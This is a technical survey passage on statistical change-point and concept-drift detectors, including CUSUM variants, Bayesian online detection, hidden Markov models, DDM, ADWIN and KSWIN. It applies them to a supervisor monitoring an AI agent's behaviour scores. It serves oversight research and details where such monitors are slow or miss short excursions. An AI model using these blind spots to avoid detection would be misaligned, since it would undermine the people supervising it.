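Temporary phases can also lead to a lasting change. When a power line fails, the network passes through several phases before it settles into a new state. Zou, Fellouris and Veeravalli (2017), in *Quickest Change Detection under Transient Dynamics*, want to detect the failure as soon as possible, in whichever phase that happens to be. Suppose there is one temporary phase, and let Z1 and Z2 be the log-likelihood ratios of the current score for the temporary and final phases against the baseline. Their dynamic CUSUM keeps two sums:

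A_n = max(0, A_(n−1)) + Z1,

B_n = max(0, A_(n−1), B_(n−1)) + Z2.

It raises an alarm when either exceeds the threshold. The sum B can take over the evidence in A at any step, so the method doesn't need to know how long the temporary phase lasts. Write I1 and I2 for the average evidence per step in the two phases. If the temporary phase lasts d steps and doesn't supply enough evidence by itself, the delay is approximately

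d + (log γ − d × I1) / I2.

For example, if an agent produces a burst of errors with a mean of three standard deviations and then settles into a smaller departure with a mean of one, I1 is 4.5 and I2 is 0.5. For an ARL of 1,000, a burst of one step reduces the delay from about 14 steps to about 6, and a burst of two steps is enough to raise the alarm by itself. The shorter delay is useful if such bursts usually lead to lasting failures, but needless alarms become more likely if the agent usually recovers. Zou and colleagues explicitly exclude the case in which the system returns to its original state.

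In *Detection and Estimation of Multiple Transient Changes*, Baron and Malov (2021) study how to detect a return to baseline. They assume that every change eventually ends, as spikes in electricity prices do after several hours or days. Their method alternates between two CUSUMs. The first is the usual one, which accumulates log(g/f), where f is the baseline density and g is the density during a change. Once it raises an alarm, the second starts from zero and accumulates log(f/g), so it rises when the scores look normal again. When the second CUSUM passes its own threshold, the method declares a "readjustment" and starts looking for the next change.

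This procedure can raise a false alarm, reporting a change during a normal period, or make a false readjustment, reporting a return to normal that hasn't happened. Baron and Malov show how to keep the probability of at least one false alarm in the whole record below α, and the probability of at least one false readjustment below β, however many changes occur. For someone supervising an agent, a false readjustment is the more dangerous mistake, because it leads them to think a departure has ended when it is still under way.

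Their method never declares a change permanent, because its model has no permanent changes. But it does provide a running judgement of whether a deviation is continuing, which the odds calculation assumed was available. A supervisor can combine the two by timing each deviation and raising the final alarm if the agent has not returned to its usual behaviour within the time limit.

### Confirmation rules

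A simpler way to wait is to raise an alarm only after m scores in a row exceed a limit. Industrial plants do something similar with an on-delay timer, which holds back an alarm until a reading has stayed past its limit for a set time. An off-delay timer keeps an alarm active until the reading has stayed normal for a set time, so that a brief return to normal doesn't cancel it.

If each normal score exceeds the limit with probability p, independently of the others, the ARL for m in a row is

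(1/p^m − 1) / (1 − p).

With m = 1 the formula gives 1/p, the Shewhart chart's ARL. If the limit stays at 2 standard deviations, requiring two scores in a row above it instead of one makes false alarms much rarer, raising the ARL from 44 steps to 1,976. The same formula gives the mean time to detect a lasting change if p is the chance of exceeding the limit after the change. For a lasting shift of two standard deviations, p is one half, and requiring two scores in a row raises the mean detection time from 2 steps to 6. Requiring five in a row would raise it to 62 steps, because a single score below the limit restarts the count.

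A longer confirmation period therefore needs a lower limit. The limits in the table below were chosen to give the four rules nearly the same ARL. The table also includes CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 for comparison. The last two columns give the chance that an excursion sets off an alarm.

| Rule | Limit | ARL | Steps to detect a lasting shift of 1 | Lasting shift of 2 | One step at 6 standard deviations | Three steps at 2 |
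|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 score | 3 | 741 | 44 | 6.3 | 99.9% | 40% |
| 3 in a row | 1.2 | 741 | 21 | 4.9 | 4% | 52% |
| 5 in a row | 0.57 | 750 | 20 | 6.4 | 3% | 16% |
| 10 in a row | −0.15 | 752 | 22 | 10.9 | 3% | 7% |
| CUSUM | – | 931 | 10.4 | 4.0 | at least 69% | at least 39% |

The three-in-a-row rule detects both lasting shifts faster than the Shewhart chart and ignores almost all one-step jumps, however large. The five-in-a-row rule also ignores most three-step excursions. CUSUM uses the size of each score, not just whether it exceeds a limit, so it detects a lasting shift of one standard deviation in about half the time, but one very large error also sets it off. A confirmation rule seems better when agents often make large errors and correct them at once, and CUSUM when departures are small.

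These ARLs depend heavily on the scores being independent. Under the five-in-a-row rule, about 28% of normal scores exceed the limit. If a score above the limit is followed by another one half the time, instead of 28% of the time, the ARL falls from 750 steps to about 110. As with CUSUM, the supervisor should set the limit using normal episodes.

Adding a timer to CUSUM itself, so that it raises the alarm only if the sum stays above its threshold for a set number of steps, doesn't work well because the sum stays high after the agent recovers. After the ten-step excursion described above, the sum would remain above a threshold of 5 for about 20 normal steps, so a ten-step timer would raise the alarm when the excursion was already over.

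Baron and Malov's return detector avoids this problem because it starts from zero. For the coding agent, the supervisor could start a clock at the first CUSUM alarm, backdate it to the estimated onset, and cancel it if the return detector signals. For a deviation of two standard deviations, each normal score adds two units to the return detector on average, so a threshold of 5 takes about three steps to reach. Because of this lag, excursions that ended in the last three steps of a 14-step clock may not have cancelled it yet, and about 8.6% of excursions set off the lasting-change alarm instead of 4.4%. Running the clock for 17 steps brings the figure back to about 4.4%. The alarm for the persistent departure then comes at step 29, with 31 steps of the episode left.

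The clock also removes many ordinary false alarms. If the first CUSUM alarm is due to chance, the scores that follow are normal, and the return detector usually cancels the clock within a few steps. The supervisor can therefore set the first threshold lower than usual and still have few final alarms. A lower threshold helps most with small deviations, which might otherwise take longer to detect than the clock takes to run.

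## Bayesian online change-point detection

CUSUM gives only one estimate of when a deviation began, the step after its last zero. Bayesian online change-point detection instead gives a probability for every possible starting step and updates all of them as each score arrives. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) introduced the version that most later work builds on. Paul Fearnhead and Zhen Liu independently reached the same idea that year.

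The method treats the stream as a series of segments. Within a segment, all scores come from one distribution. At each change point, the model draws the parameters of a new distribution, such as its mean, from a prior, independently of the old ones. The algorithm tracks a single unknown, the run length, or the number of steps since the last change point. At each step the run length can only grow by one or fall to zero, which keeps the calculation small.

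### How the algorithm works

The chance that it falls to zero is the hazard rate H. For a segment that has reached τ steps, it is

H(τ) = P(segment lasts exactly τ steps) / P(segment lasts at least τ steps).

A constant hazard of 1/λ means that segments last λ steps on average and that a long segment is no more likely to end than a short one. Adams and MacKay used a constant hazard in all their tests.

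Under the convention that the current score may itself be the first of a new segment, each update goes as follows:

1. For every run length r that was possible after the previous score, calculate π_r, the probability density of the new score if that segment continues. This depends only on the scores in the segment so far.
2. Calculate π_new, the density of the new score if it starts a new segment. This depends only on the prior.
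3. Growth: multiply the old probability of r by π_r and by 1 − H. The result is the weight of run length r + 1.
4. Reset: multiply each old probability by H and by π_new, and add up the results. The sum is the weight of run length zero.
5. Normalization: divide every weight by their total, so that they become probabilities.
6. Add the new score to the stored summary of each segment.

If the scores are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and the segment's mean has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 9, the summary is the number of scores n and their sum s. The predicted distribution of the next score is Gaussian with mean sv and variance 1 + v, where v = 1/(n + 1/9).

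Adams and MacKay's printed algorithm instead counts the current score as part of the old segment, so a run length of zero means that the next score will start a new one. With a constant hazard, the probability of run length zero then equals H after every score, whatever the data, so an alarm set on that probability would never sound. The evidence for a change appears one step later, at run length one.

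The number of possible run lengths grows by one per step, so each update takes more computation than the last. Adams and MacKay suggest pruning, which means discarding the least likely run lengths once their total probability is below some limit such as 10⁻⁴. The average computation per step then stays roughly proportional to the expected run length.

### A two-step excursion

Suppose earlier episodes have established that the agent's normal scores follow N(0, 1). The mean of any new segment comes from N(0, 9), the hazard is 0.01, and the detector assigns probability 1 to there having been no change so far. The next score is 3.

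The observation's density under the baseline is 0.0044. If the observation starts a new segment, the predicted distribution is N(0, 10) and the density is 0.0804, about 18 times as high. The weights are 0.99 × 0.0044 for no change and 0.01 × 0.0804 for a change. Normalising these weights gives a 15% probability of a change.

A second score of 3 leaves three explanations:

| Explanation | Weight | Probability |
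|---|---|---|
| Still the baseline | 0.845 × 0.99 × 0.0044 = 0.0037 | 7.7% |
| New segment since the first 3 | 0.155 × 0.99 × 0.2826 = 0.0433 | 90.6% |
| New segment since the second 3 | 0.01 × 0.0804 = 0.0008 | 1.7% |

The density in the middle row is high because the predictive distribution for the next score is N(2.7, 1.9) if the segment began with a 3. The probability of a change is now 92%, which would trigger a supervisor's alarm set at 90%. CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 would be exactly at its threshold.

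The 92% is the probability that the distribution has changed, not that the change will last. This probability can still fall after the alarm has sounded. If the next two scores are both zero, it drops to 41% and then 15%, because chance becomes the more likely explanation for the two scores of 3.

The run length still helps in judging persistence, since the odds that a change will last depend mainly on the time since its onset. A supervisor could raise the alarm only when it is probable that the current segment differs from the baseline and has lasted at least 14 steps.

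### Choosing the hazard and the prior

The hazard should reflect how often the relevant kind of change occurs. Adams and MacKay set λ to 250 for measurements from an oil well and for daily stock returns, and to 1,000 for weekly counts of coal-mining disasters. If a fifth of 50-step episodes contain a departure, the hazard for departures is about 0.004 per step. The hazard for all deviations is much higher, and the basic algorithm cannot distinguish departures from other deviations.

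In the example, the choice has the following effect on the probability of a change:

| Hazard | After one score of 3 | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 1.8% | 54% | 98.9% |

Lowering the hazard tenfold reduces the log-odds of a change by about 2.3. A large deviation offsets this within one step, but a lasting shift of one standard deviation takes nearly five steps longer to detect.

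The prior for the new mean also matters. A very wide prior allows for large changes, but it spreads its probability over means that never occur, which lowers the density it gives to every plausible score. Raising the standard deviation from 3 to 30 lowers the probability of a change after two scores of 3 from 92% to 66%. Records of past failures are the best guide to both choices, and a prior centred above the baseline would suit a score that rises, and never falls, when an agent goes wrong.

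### Robust versions

The algorithm does not tolerate large isolated errors. A single score of 3 gives a change a probability of only 15%, but a single score of 10 makes a change almost certain at any reasonable hazard, because the log-density of a Gaussian falls with the square of the distance from the mean and has no lower limit. *Bernstein Polynomial Processes for Continuous Time Change Detection* (2025) notes a related effect, in which a distant outlier can look like two change points, one just before it and one just after.

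Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2018), in *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences*, produced the first robust version of the algorithm. Ordinary Bayesian updating adds the log-density, log f(x), for each observation. They replace it with

(1/β) f(x)^β − (1/(1 + β)) ∫ f(z)^(1+β) dz,

which approaches log f(x), up to a constant, as β approaches zero. For a distant score, the first term approaches zero instead of minus infinity, so the evidence against the baseline is limited. An observation's influence on the estimated parameters first rises with its distance from the prediction and then falls, as if the method increasingly regarded it as an outlier. The method is "doubly" robust because it makes this replacement twice, once for the run length and once for the parameters of each segment.

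Applying the replacement only to the run length in our example, with β = 0.15, changes the probability of a change as follows:

| Scores since onset | Ordinary version | Robust version |
|---|---|---|
| One at 3 | 15% | 5% |
| One at 10 | almost 100% | 10% |
| Two at 3 | 92% | 45% |
| Three at 3 | 99.9% | 92% |

No single score, however large, can raise the robust version's probability of a change above 24%. Knoblauch and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression models, showing that with suitable settings, one outlier can never make a change more likely than not. The proof covers only a single outlier, and the last row shows why it would be hard to extend to several. Three moderately high scores in a row look like the start of a real change, so the robust version reports them, only one step later than the ordinary one. A tool that fails once and returns a strange value would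 therefore no longer set off the alarm, but the coding agent's five wasted steps still would.

*Bernstein Polynomial Processes* uses a simpler remedy, which is to give the noise heavier tails. Knoblauch and colleagues object that this raises the density of an outlier under both the old segment and a new one, so the ratio between them hardly changes. Whether that happens seems to depend on the model. In our example, where the baseline is known exactly, replacing the Gaussian noise with a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom lowers the probability of a change after a score of 10 to about 11%, because the density under the baseline rises enormously while the density under a new segment less than doubles.

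Knoblauch and colleagues tested their method on the oil-well measurements and kept the outliers, which earlier studies, including Adams and MacKay's, had removed. In the ordinary version, the most likely run length fell to zero 145 times, and over 90% of the changes declared this way were false. With a better rule, which finds the most probable set of change points for the whole record, the ordinary version still flagged eight outliers as changes, while the robust version flagged none. On air pollution readings from 29 stations in London, the robust version found one change, which matched the introduction of the congestion charge in 2003, while over 90% of the ordinary version's changes were again false. An update took less than half a second, which is fast enough for most agents.

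The β version is slow because it has to approximate each segment's parameters numerically. *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch, 2023) removes this step. Its method fits each segment by matching the slope of its log-density to the data, giving less weight to scores further from a reference distribution. For a Gaussian reference with standard deviation 1, the weight of a score at distance d from the mean is 1/(1 + d²), which is a tenth at a distance of 3 and about a hundredth at 10. For many common distributions, this gives exact updates that need only simple algebra. In the paper's tests, the method was over ten times as fast as the β version and, for a single score, as fast as the ordinary algorithm.

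They also measured accuracy on ten simulated streams, each with 600 observations, six changes and 2% outliers:

| Measure | Ordinary version | Robust version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reported changes that were real | 60% | 91% |
| Share of real changes found | 83% | 88% |
| Mean delay in steps | 1.05 | 1.64 |

Altamirano and colleagues conclude that robustness causes no delay. The average delay is about half a step longer with the robust method, although ten streams are too few to establish a difference of that size. They also calculated the reference distribution from the full data set, which is a more practical concern because some of those observations would not yet have arrived in live use. They report that the choice had little effect, and for agents the distribution could come from earlier normal episodes.

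Two of their examples from financial markets resemble a passing change and a lasting one. In 2013, a false report of explosions at the White House sent the Dow Jones index down 150 points within seconds, but it soon recovered. The ordinary version reported three changes that day and the robust version none. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, both versions detected the lasting fall in prices. The contrast is encouraging, but the stock data had one value per minute, so the 2013 drop affected very few observations. An agent that errs for five or ten steps would affect more.

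### When the score returns to normal

If an excursion lasts long enough to rule out the baseline, the algorithm reports a second change when the excursion ends. Suppose five scores of 3 are followed by scores of 0. After the fifth 3, the probability that the baseline still holds is below one in a million. The probability that another segment has begun is 11% after the first 0, 56% after the second and 87% after the third. The probability that nothing has changed since the start is still below 0.01%, so a detector that raises an alarm on any change since the start would keep raising it after the agent had recovered.

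This happens because the model keeps no information from earlier segments. It draws the mean of the third segment from N(0, 9), as it did for the second, and has to learn again that the mean is close to zero. *Flow-Corrected Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Contextual Bandits* (2026) describes a remedy for programs that choose between actions whose rewards change over time. The program stores what it has learned about each regime (a period of stable behaviour). When a CUSUM on its squared prediction errors signals a change, the program checks how well each stored regime fits the recent observations. It reloads the best one if the fit is good enough and otherwise creates a new one. An agent monitor could store the baseline as its first regime and recognise a return to it.

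*ARCADE* (Yadav, Das and colleagues, 2025), a control method for robots, also aims to ignore brief disturbances and adapt to lasting ones, such as a drone dropping its load in flight. It keeps several possible histories of changes at once, and when a change seems likely, it reduces the weight of past data without discarding them. For monitoring, this adaptation has the same drawback as a moving baseline, because the model would also learn to predict the agent's changed behaviour.

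A hidden Markov model can represent the distinction directly. It assumes that the agent is always in one of a few unobserved states, and it updates the probability of each state with every score. Three states are enough: normal, excursion and departed. Let a and b be the chances per step that a normal agent starts an excursion or a departure, and q the chance that an excursion ends. A departure never ends. If n, e and d are the current probabilities of the three states, and f0 and f1 are the densities of the scores on and off the baseline, the new weights are

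normal: f0(x) × [(1 − a − b)n + qe],

excursion: f1(x) × [an + (1 − q)e],

departed: f1(x) × [bn + d].

Dividing by their total turns them into probabilities, as before. With a = 0.02, b = 0.001 and q = 0.2, excursions are 20 times as common as departures and last five steps on average. If scores follow N(0, 1) on the baseline and N(3, 1) off it, a series of scores of 3 gives:

| Scores of 3 in a row | Off the baseline | Departed |
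|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 3% |
| 2 | 99% | 6% |
| 5 | over 99% | 11% |
| 10 | over 99% | 27% |
| 15 | over 99% | 53% |
| 28 | over 99% | 95% |

The middle column shows what the run-length algorithm computes, and the last column shows what the supervisor needs to know. If the agent recovers after five steps, a single score of 0 brings the probability of the normal state back to 95%, with no need for a new segment. The odds of persistence grow almost exactly as fast as the limit allows here, and the model doesn't need a separate clock or return detector.

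The weakness is that it assumes a constant q, which implies that an excursion's chance of ending never falls. The evidence on agents contradicts this. *Bayesian Online Prediction of Change Points* (2019) extends the run-length algorithm by giving each segment a type and a duration, and the durations of each type can follow any distribution. A supervisor could use normal, excursion and departed segments as the types, and so allow for a few very long excursions. *Bayesian online collective anomaly and change point detection in fine-grained time series* (2025) also aims to detect both change points and collective anomalies, which are stretches of unusual observations.

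Someone also has to check that the states mean what their names suggest. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) fits a hidden Markov model in which an unobserved state affects a language model's chance of success on each task, and notes that the states have no predefined interpretation. A model fitted to agents' scores without labels might just as easily end up with states that correspond to "reading files" and "running tests". *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) avoids hidden states by building a Markov chain from agents' observed steps, with success and fatal failure as states that the agent can't leave. Its results are meaningful only if checks confirm that the next state depends only on the current one. Lee's example of 32 off-path calls in a row suggests that simple versions of such a chain would often fail these checks. The safest way to estimate a, b, q and f1 for the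 three-state model is from episodes in which people have marked the deviations.

### From a probability to an alarm

Adams and MacKay designed their algorithm mainly to predict the next observation, so it outputs probabilities, not alarms. The obvious rule is to raise an alarm when the probability that a change has occurred passes some level c, such as 90%. Albert Shiryaev proved in the 1960s that no other rule with the same probability of a false alarm has a shorter mean delay, provided that there is one change, its hazard is constant, and the distributions before and after it are known.

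However, that false-alarm probability is an average over the possible times of the change, and it assumes that changes are as frequent as the hazard implies. A hazard of 0.01 implies a change in 39% of 50-step episodes. Suppose that only 5% of episodes contain a change, and that the detector catches all of these but raises an alarm in 5% of the others. About half of its alarms are then false, even though it reported at least a 90% probability of a change each time.

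The ARL, which describes a stream that never changes, is a separate matter. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky show that in Shiryaev's setting the probability of a change is

R / (R + 1/H),

where R follows almost the same recursion as the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, except that each likelihood ratio is divided by 1 − H. A level of 90% therefore corresponds to a threshold on R of 9/H, which is 900 for a hazard of 0.01 and 90 for a hazard of 0.1. Changing the hazard changes the ARL even if c stays the same.

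A rough lower limit on the ARL holds for any prior on the new segments. After n steps, (1 − H)^n divided by the probability of no change is the likelihood ratio of the whole model to the baseline, so its expected value is 1 when nothing has changed. It follows that the ARL is at least

log(1/(1 − c)) / log(1/(1 − H)).

For c = 90%, the lower limit on the average run length (ARL) is 22 steps with a hazard of 0.1, 229 with a hazard of 0.01 and 2,301 with a hazard of 0.001. The actual ARL is usually longer and depends on the prior for the new mean. The lower limit does not hold if the baseline is wrong or the scores are correlated.

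A supervisor can correct this by calibrating the threshold on normal episodes, in which no change occurs. They run the detector over each episode, record the highest value it reaches, and choose the threshold that only 5% of these highest values exceed. With 200 episodes, the true false-alarm probability will typically be within one or two percentage points of 5%. The log-odds of a change work better for this than the probability, which soon gets too close to 100% to compare. After five scores of 3, for instance, the probability is 99.99998%.

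The normal episodes used to set the threshold should include those in which the agent strayed and recovered, since these are the most common cause of needless alarms. But including them can make the detector very slow. If more than 5% of normal episodes contain five steps at 3, the threshold has to exceed log-odds of 15.5, and a lasting shift of one standard deviation would take roughly 40 steps to reach it.

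The algorithm can also be altered so that its errors can be bounded in advance. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detector achieves Optimal Detection Delay* (2020) analyses a variant that is easier to study than the original, and proves bounds on its false-alarm rate and detection delay when the distributions before and after the change are unknown. The delay matches the known lower bound.

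### Bagel

Calibration is central to *Bagel* (Yang, Fearnhead and Grose, 2026), a recent method designed for long streams. It considers at most one change, because a monitor usually needs to know only whether something has changed yet. This allows the distribution after the change to depend on the one before it, so Bagel can detect a bend in a trend, or a shift in a score that also follows a daily cycle. Neither case fits Adams and MacKay's assumption that segments are unrelated.

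Yang and colleagues also keep the prior probability of a change constant over time instead of letting it build up. They reason that if a monitor is still running at step 1,000, a change at step 100 is unlikely, because the monitor would probably have caught it. The value of this probability does not matter once the threshold has been calibrated on data without a change, because a different value would lead to a different threshold but the same alarms. Since they treat every possible change point as equally likely, their statistic is similar to the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic.

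They also propose Bagel, an alternative to pruning. Pruning can discard a starting step that looks unlikely now but may later become the best explanation. Bagel instead merges neighbouring starting steps that imply similar distributions after the change, so it keeps some probability for every step. For each starting step, it multiplies the step's probability by the difference between its implied distribution and its neighbour's, then merges the pair with the smallest product.

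Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated streams of 2,000 observations with a change in the middle, using thresholds calibrated to a 5% false-alarm rate. Each method could keep 50 candidates. For a change in the mean, Bagel's average delay was 282 steps, the same as for the exact calculation, while pruning's was 306. The methods differed much more in locating the change, which matters when a supervisor has to choose a checkpoint to return to. Each method reported a set of steps meant to contain the change with 95% probability. According to the exact calculation, Bagel's sets missed that target by 0.3 percentage points on average, and pruning's missed it by 57.

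Bagel's assumption of a single change is less suitable for excursions. Bagel can't treat the score's return to normal as a second change, so the normal scores that follow have to offset the evidence from the whole excursion. In our earlier example, after five scores of 3, it would take 34 normal scores to cancel the evidence for a change at the start of the excursion.

Yang and colleagues also tested Bagel on data from language models, though these concern server load rather than agent behaviour. They took a week of 2024 records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and calculated the average number of tokens generated per coding request in each five-minute interval. They used the first day as the baseline, and their model allowed for a trend and a daily cycle. They set the threshold so that 10% of simulated six-day streams without a change would raise an alarm.

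Bagel raised three alarms over the remaining six days, about 35 minutes, 23 hours and 100 minutes (7, 278 and 20 intervals) after the changes it estimated. The second alarm took so long because the change was mainly in the daily cycle, and such a change becomes visible only as the day goes on. Nobody knows when the load really changed, so these delays are measured from Bagel's own estimates, which do match visible shifts in the data. Two of the estimated changes fall about a day apart, over a weekend, and may reflect the ordinary weekly pattern of work, which a baseline taken from a single Friday could not include.

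## Concept-drift detectors from machine learning

Machine-learning researchers took up change detection to decide when to retrain a model. The model is typically a classifier, a program that sorts each item in a stream into a category, such as "fraud" or "not fraud". Fraudsters change their tactics, so a classifier trained on last year's payments makes more and more mistakes. Concept drift is a change of this kind, either in the data a model receives or in the relation between its inputs and the right answers.

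In 2004, Gama, Medas and colleagues showed in *Learning with Drift Detection* how much retraining on the right data can matter. They predicted price changes in an Australian electricity market. On the final day, a model trained on more than two years of records was wrong 18.7% of the time, while one trained only on the latest 3,836 records, which their detector had selected, was wrong 10.4% of the time.

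*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) describes four kinds of drift. In sudden drift, a new pattern replaces the old one all at once. In gradual drift, the two patterns alternate for a while, with the new one becoming steadily more common. Incremental drift passes through intermediate stages, as a slowly changing climate does. In recurring drift, an earlier pattern comes back, as holiday spending does. An excursion is a short recurring drift, because the baseline soon returns. Gradual drift is difficult for a detector that should ignore excursions, because it begins as a series of them.

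Researchers distinguish real drift, which changes the right answer for a given input, from virtual drift, which changes only the mix of inputs. For an agent, a batch of unusually hard tasks is virtual drift.

### DDM and EDDM

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama and colleagues introduced, reads a stream of right and wrong decisions. After i decisions, let p_i be the share that were wrong. Its standard error is

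s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i).

DDM remembers the values of p and s from the point at which their sum was lowest, and calls them p_min and s_min. It then applies two rules:

warning if p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2s_min,

drift if p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3s_min.

DDM makes its first comparison after about 30 decisions, because the standard error is unreliable before then. When DDM signals drift, the classifier learns a new model from the items that have arrived since the warning. If the error rate falls again after a warning, Gama and colleagues treat the warning as a false alarm and keep the old model.

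Suppose a classifier makes 10% errors over 400 decisions. Then p_min is 0.1 and s_min is 0.015, so the warning level is 0.13 and the drift level is 0.145. Now the error rate rises to 30%. After 32 more decisions, the overall error rate is 11.5% and p + s reaches 0.130, which gives a warning. After 70, the overall rate is 13.0% and p + s reaches 0.145, which signals drift. (These figures leave out random variation.)

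An excursion of 40 decisions raises p + s to 0.134, which triggers a warning but no drift signal. The warning continues for about 67 decisions after the excursion ends, because the effect of the extra errors on the average fades slowly.

This tolerance for excursions depends on how long the stream has been running. After 4,000 normal decisions instead of 400, the detector takes 198 decisions to signal the same rise to 30%, because p_i averages over everything since the start. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2013), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, recommend error estimates that give old decisions gradually less weight, which would reduce this problem. Detection can also be too slow after a short history. If an agent errs on 10% of its first 30 steps and 30% of later ones, the warning comes at step 41 and the drift signal at step 72, after a 60-step episode has ended.

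DDM also tends to raise false alarms with very accurate classifiers. If the first 30 decisions are all correct, p_min and s_min are both zero, and the next error is enough to signal drift. With a constant error rate of 2%, this happens in just over half of streams.

The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) measures the number of decisions between successive errors instead. It calculates the average distance p′ and the standard deviation s′, and remembers the highest value that p′ + 2s′ has reached. According to scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.EDDM*, a software manual, the aim is to find gradual drift sooner without losing much on sudden drift. The method gives a warning when

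(p′ + 2s′) / (p′_max + 2s′_max) < 0.95,

and signals drift when the ratio is below 0.90. It usually waits for 30 errors before it can signal anything, a default that heimdall's *Adapted Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) method* lists. At an error rate of 10%, those 30 errors take about 300 decisions, and few agents' episodes last that long.

In the example above, EDDM would give its warning after about 20 decisions and its drift signal after about 43, well before DDM. But it also raises many more false alarms. After 40 independent errors at a constant rate of 10%, p′ + 2s′ has a standard error of about 19% of its value, so a fall of 10% from the highest value so far could easily happen by chance. Khan and Sadaoui also describe EDDM as sensitive to noise and prone to false positives.

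### Page-Hinkley and ADWIN

The Page-Hinkley test is a close relative of CUSUM. It adds up how far each score x_t lies above the average of all scores so far, less a small allowance δ:

m_t = m_(t−1) + x_t − (average of x_1, …, x_t) − δ.

It raises an alarm when m_t is more than λ above its lowest value so far. Replacing the running average with the true baseline mean would give exactly the CUSUM recursion, with δ as the allowance k and λ as the threshold h. Using the running average means the user doesn't have to estimate a baseline, but the average also rises after a change, which hides part of the change.

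With the common settings δ = 0.005 and λ = 50, the test signals a change after about 50 more errors than the running average predicts, which takes about 365 decisions in the example. A 40-decision excursion raises the sum by about 7, but the sum then takes around 415 normal decisions to return to zero because the allowance δ is so small.

*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduces ADWIN (adaptive windowing). ADWIN keeps a window of recent scores that grows while their average is stable and shrinks when it changes, so users don't have to choose a fixed length. At each step, it splits the window at various points and compares the average of the older scores with that of the newer ones. If the averages differ by more than a threshold at any split, ADWIN drops the oldest scores until no such split remains, and users treat this cut as a drift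 signal.

Let n = n0 + n1 and 1/m = 1/n0 + 1/n1. For independent scores between 0 and 1, the original bound is

ε = √[ (1/(2m)) × log(4n/δ) ],

where δ is now the permitted chance of a false cut at each step. This bound assumes the largest variance that such scores could have. The version for practical use includes the variance σ² of the scores in the window:

ε = √[ (2σ²/m) × log(2n/δ) ] + (2/(3m)) × log(2n/δ).

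The variance term matters when scores vary little. Suppose a score has a standard deviation of 0.1 and its mean rises by 0.1 after 400 normal steps. With δ = 0.002, the original bound would never detect this, while the practical one would need about 276 steps. An error in this formula can disable the detector. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) found that an ADWIN without the variance term never raised an alarm in 100-turn dialogues.

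The next table shows the results of applying each method to the rise in the error rate from 10% to 30% after 400 decisions. The CUSUM in the last row is given both error rates, and its threshold of log(1,000) guarantees an ARL of at least 1,000 decisions. The other methods have different false-alarm rates, so the results are not a ranking.

| Method | Warning after | Signal after |
|---|---|---|
| DDM | 32 decisions | 70 decisions |
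| EDDM | 20 | 43 |
| Page-Hinkley (δ = 0.005, λ = 50) | – | 365 |
| ADWIN (δ = 0.002) | – | 340 |
| CUSUM with known error rates | – | 45 |

ADWIN is poorly suited to a single episode. The coding agent's persistent departure begins after only 11 steps. ADWIN with δ = 0.002 would raise no alarm by step 60, even if every step before the change were right and every step after it were wrong.

### Comparing whole distributions

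KSWIN, introduced in 2020, compares more than averages. It keeps a window of, for example, the last 100 scores. At each step it takes the newest 30 and draws another 30 at random from the older 70. It then finds the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the two samples, which is the largest gap between the shares of scores that fall below any given value. With r scores in each sample, it raises an alarm when this distance exceeds

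√(−log(α)/r),

or 0.42 for r = 30 and α = 0.005.

A lasting shift of two standard deviations in a Gaussian score produces a gap of 0.68 once all 30 recent scores come from the new distribution. On average, about 19 of the 30 must be new before the gap passes 0.42, so most ten-step excursions of this size would go unnoticed. A shift of one standard deviation produces a gap of only 0.38, so detection depends on chance. KSWIN can in principle detect a change in spread with no change in the mean, but even a tenfold increase in the standard deviation produces a gap of just 0.40. Like any moving baseline, the window also absorbs a lasting change, here within 100 steps.

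### What the benchmarks found

Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, tested several of these detectors on streams of 20,000 items, some with a change halfway and some without. There were ten streams of each type. With default settings, the results were:

| Detector | False alarms | Missed changes | Delay when detected (items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% on the SEA streams | 56 to 5,320 |
| DDM | 65% | 5% | 21 to 660 |
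| EDDM | 100% | – | – |
| Page-Hinkley | 13% | 5% | 90 to 690 |

In the SEA streams, the threshold that separates two categories changes. Oda then tried to tune each detector until it raised no false alarms on unchanging streams. No setting of DDM or EDDM achieved this, and Page-Hinkley did so only with a detection threshold so high that it missed every SEA change.

Page-Hinkley looks good in this comparison but was among the worst methods in a larger one. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) shuffled seven real datasets to remove any existing drift, then inserted four kinds of change, repeating each test 50 times. Two window methods, SEED and STEPD, were the most consistent. Tuning did not fix Page-Hinkley's weakness, so the researchers conclude that it is fundamental.

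Another possible explanation is the range of settings they searched. The usual software version of Page-Hinkley multiplies the previous sum by a forgetting factor at every step. With a factor of 0.9, the sum of an error stream can never exceed 10, so it cannot reach even the lowest threshold they tried, which was 30. Half of the forgetting factors they tried have this problem, and the rest still require a large surplus of errors to reach the threshold.

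Even the best detectors in this benchmark raised many false alarms. When drift was gradual, between 9% and 33% of SEED's alarms were correct, depending on the kind of change. GMA found nearly every change, but only 5% to 8% of its alarms were correct. Sudden drift was generally easier to detect. ABCD(X), which monitors the inputs instead of the errors, was almost perfect when the researchers suddenly reordered the input features, but it detected none of the changes when they altered only the labels.

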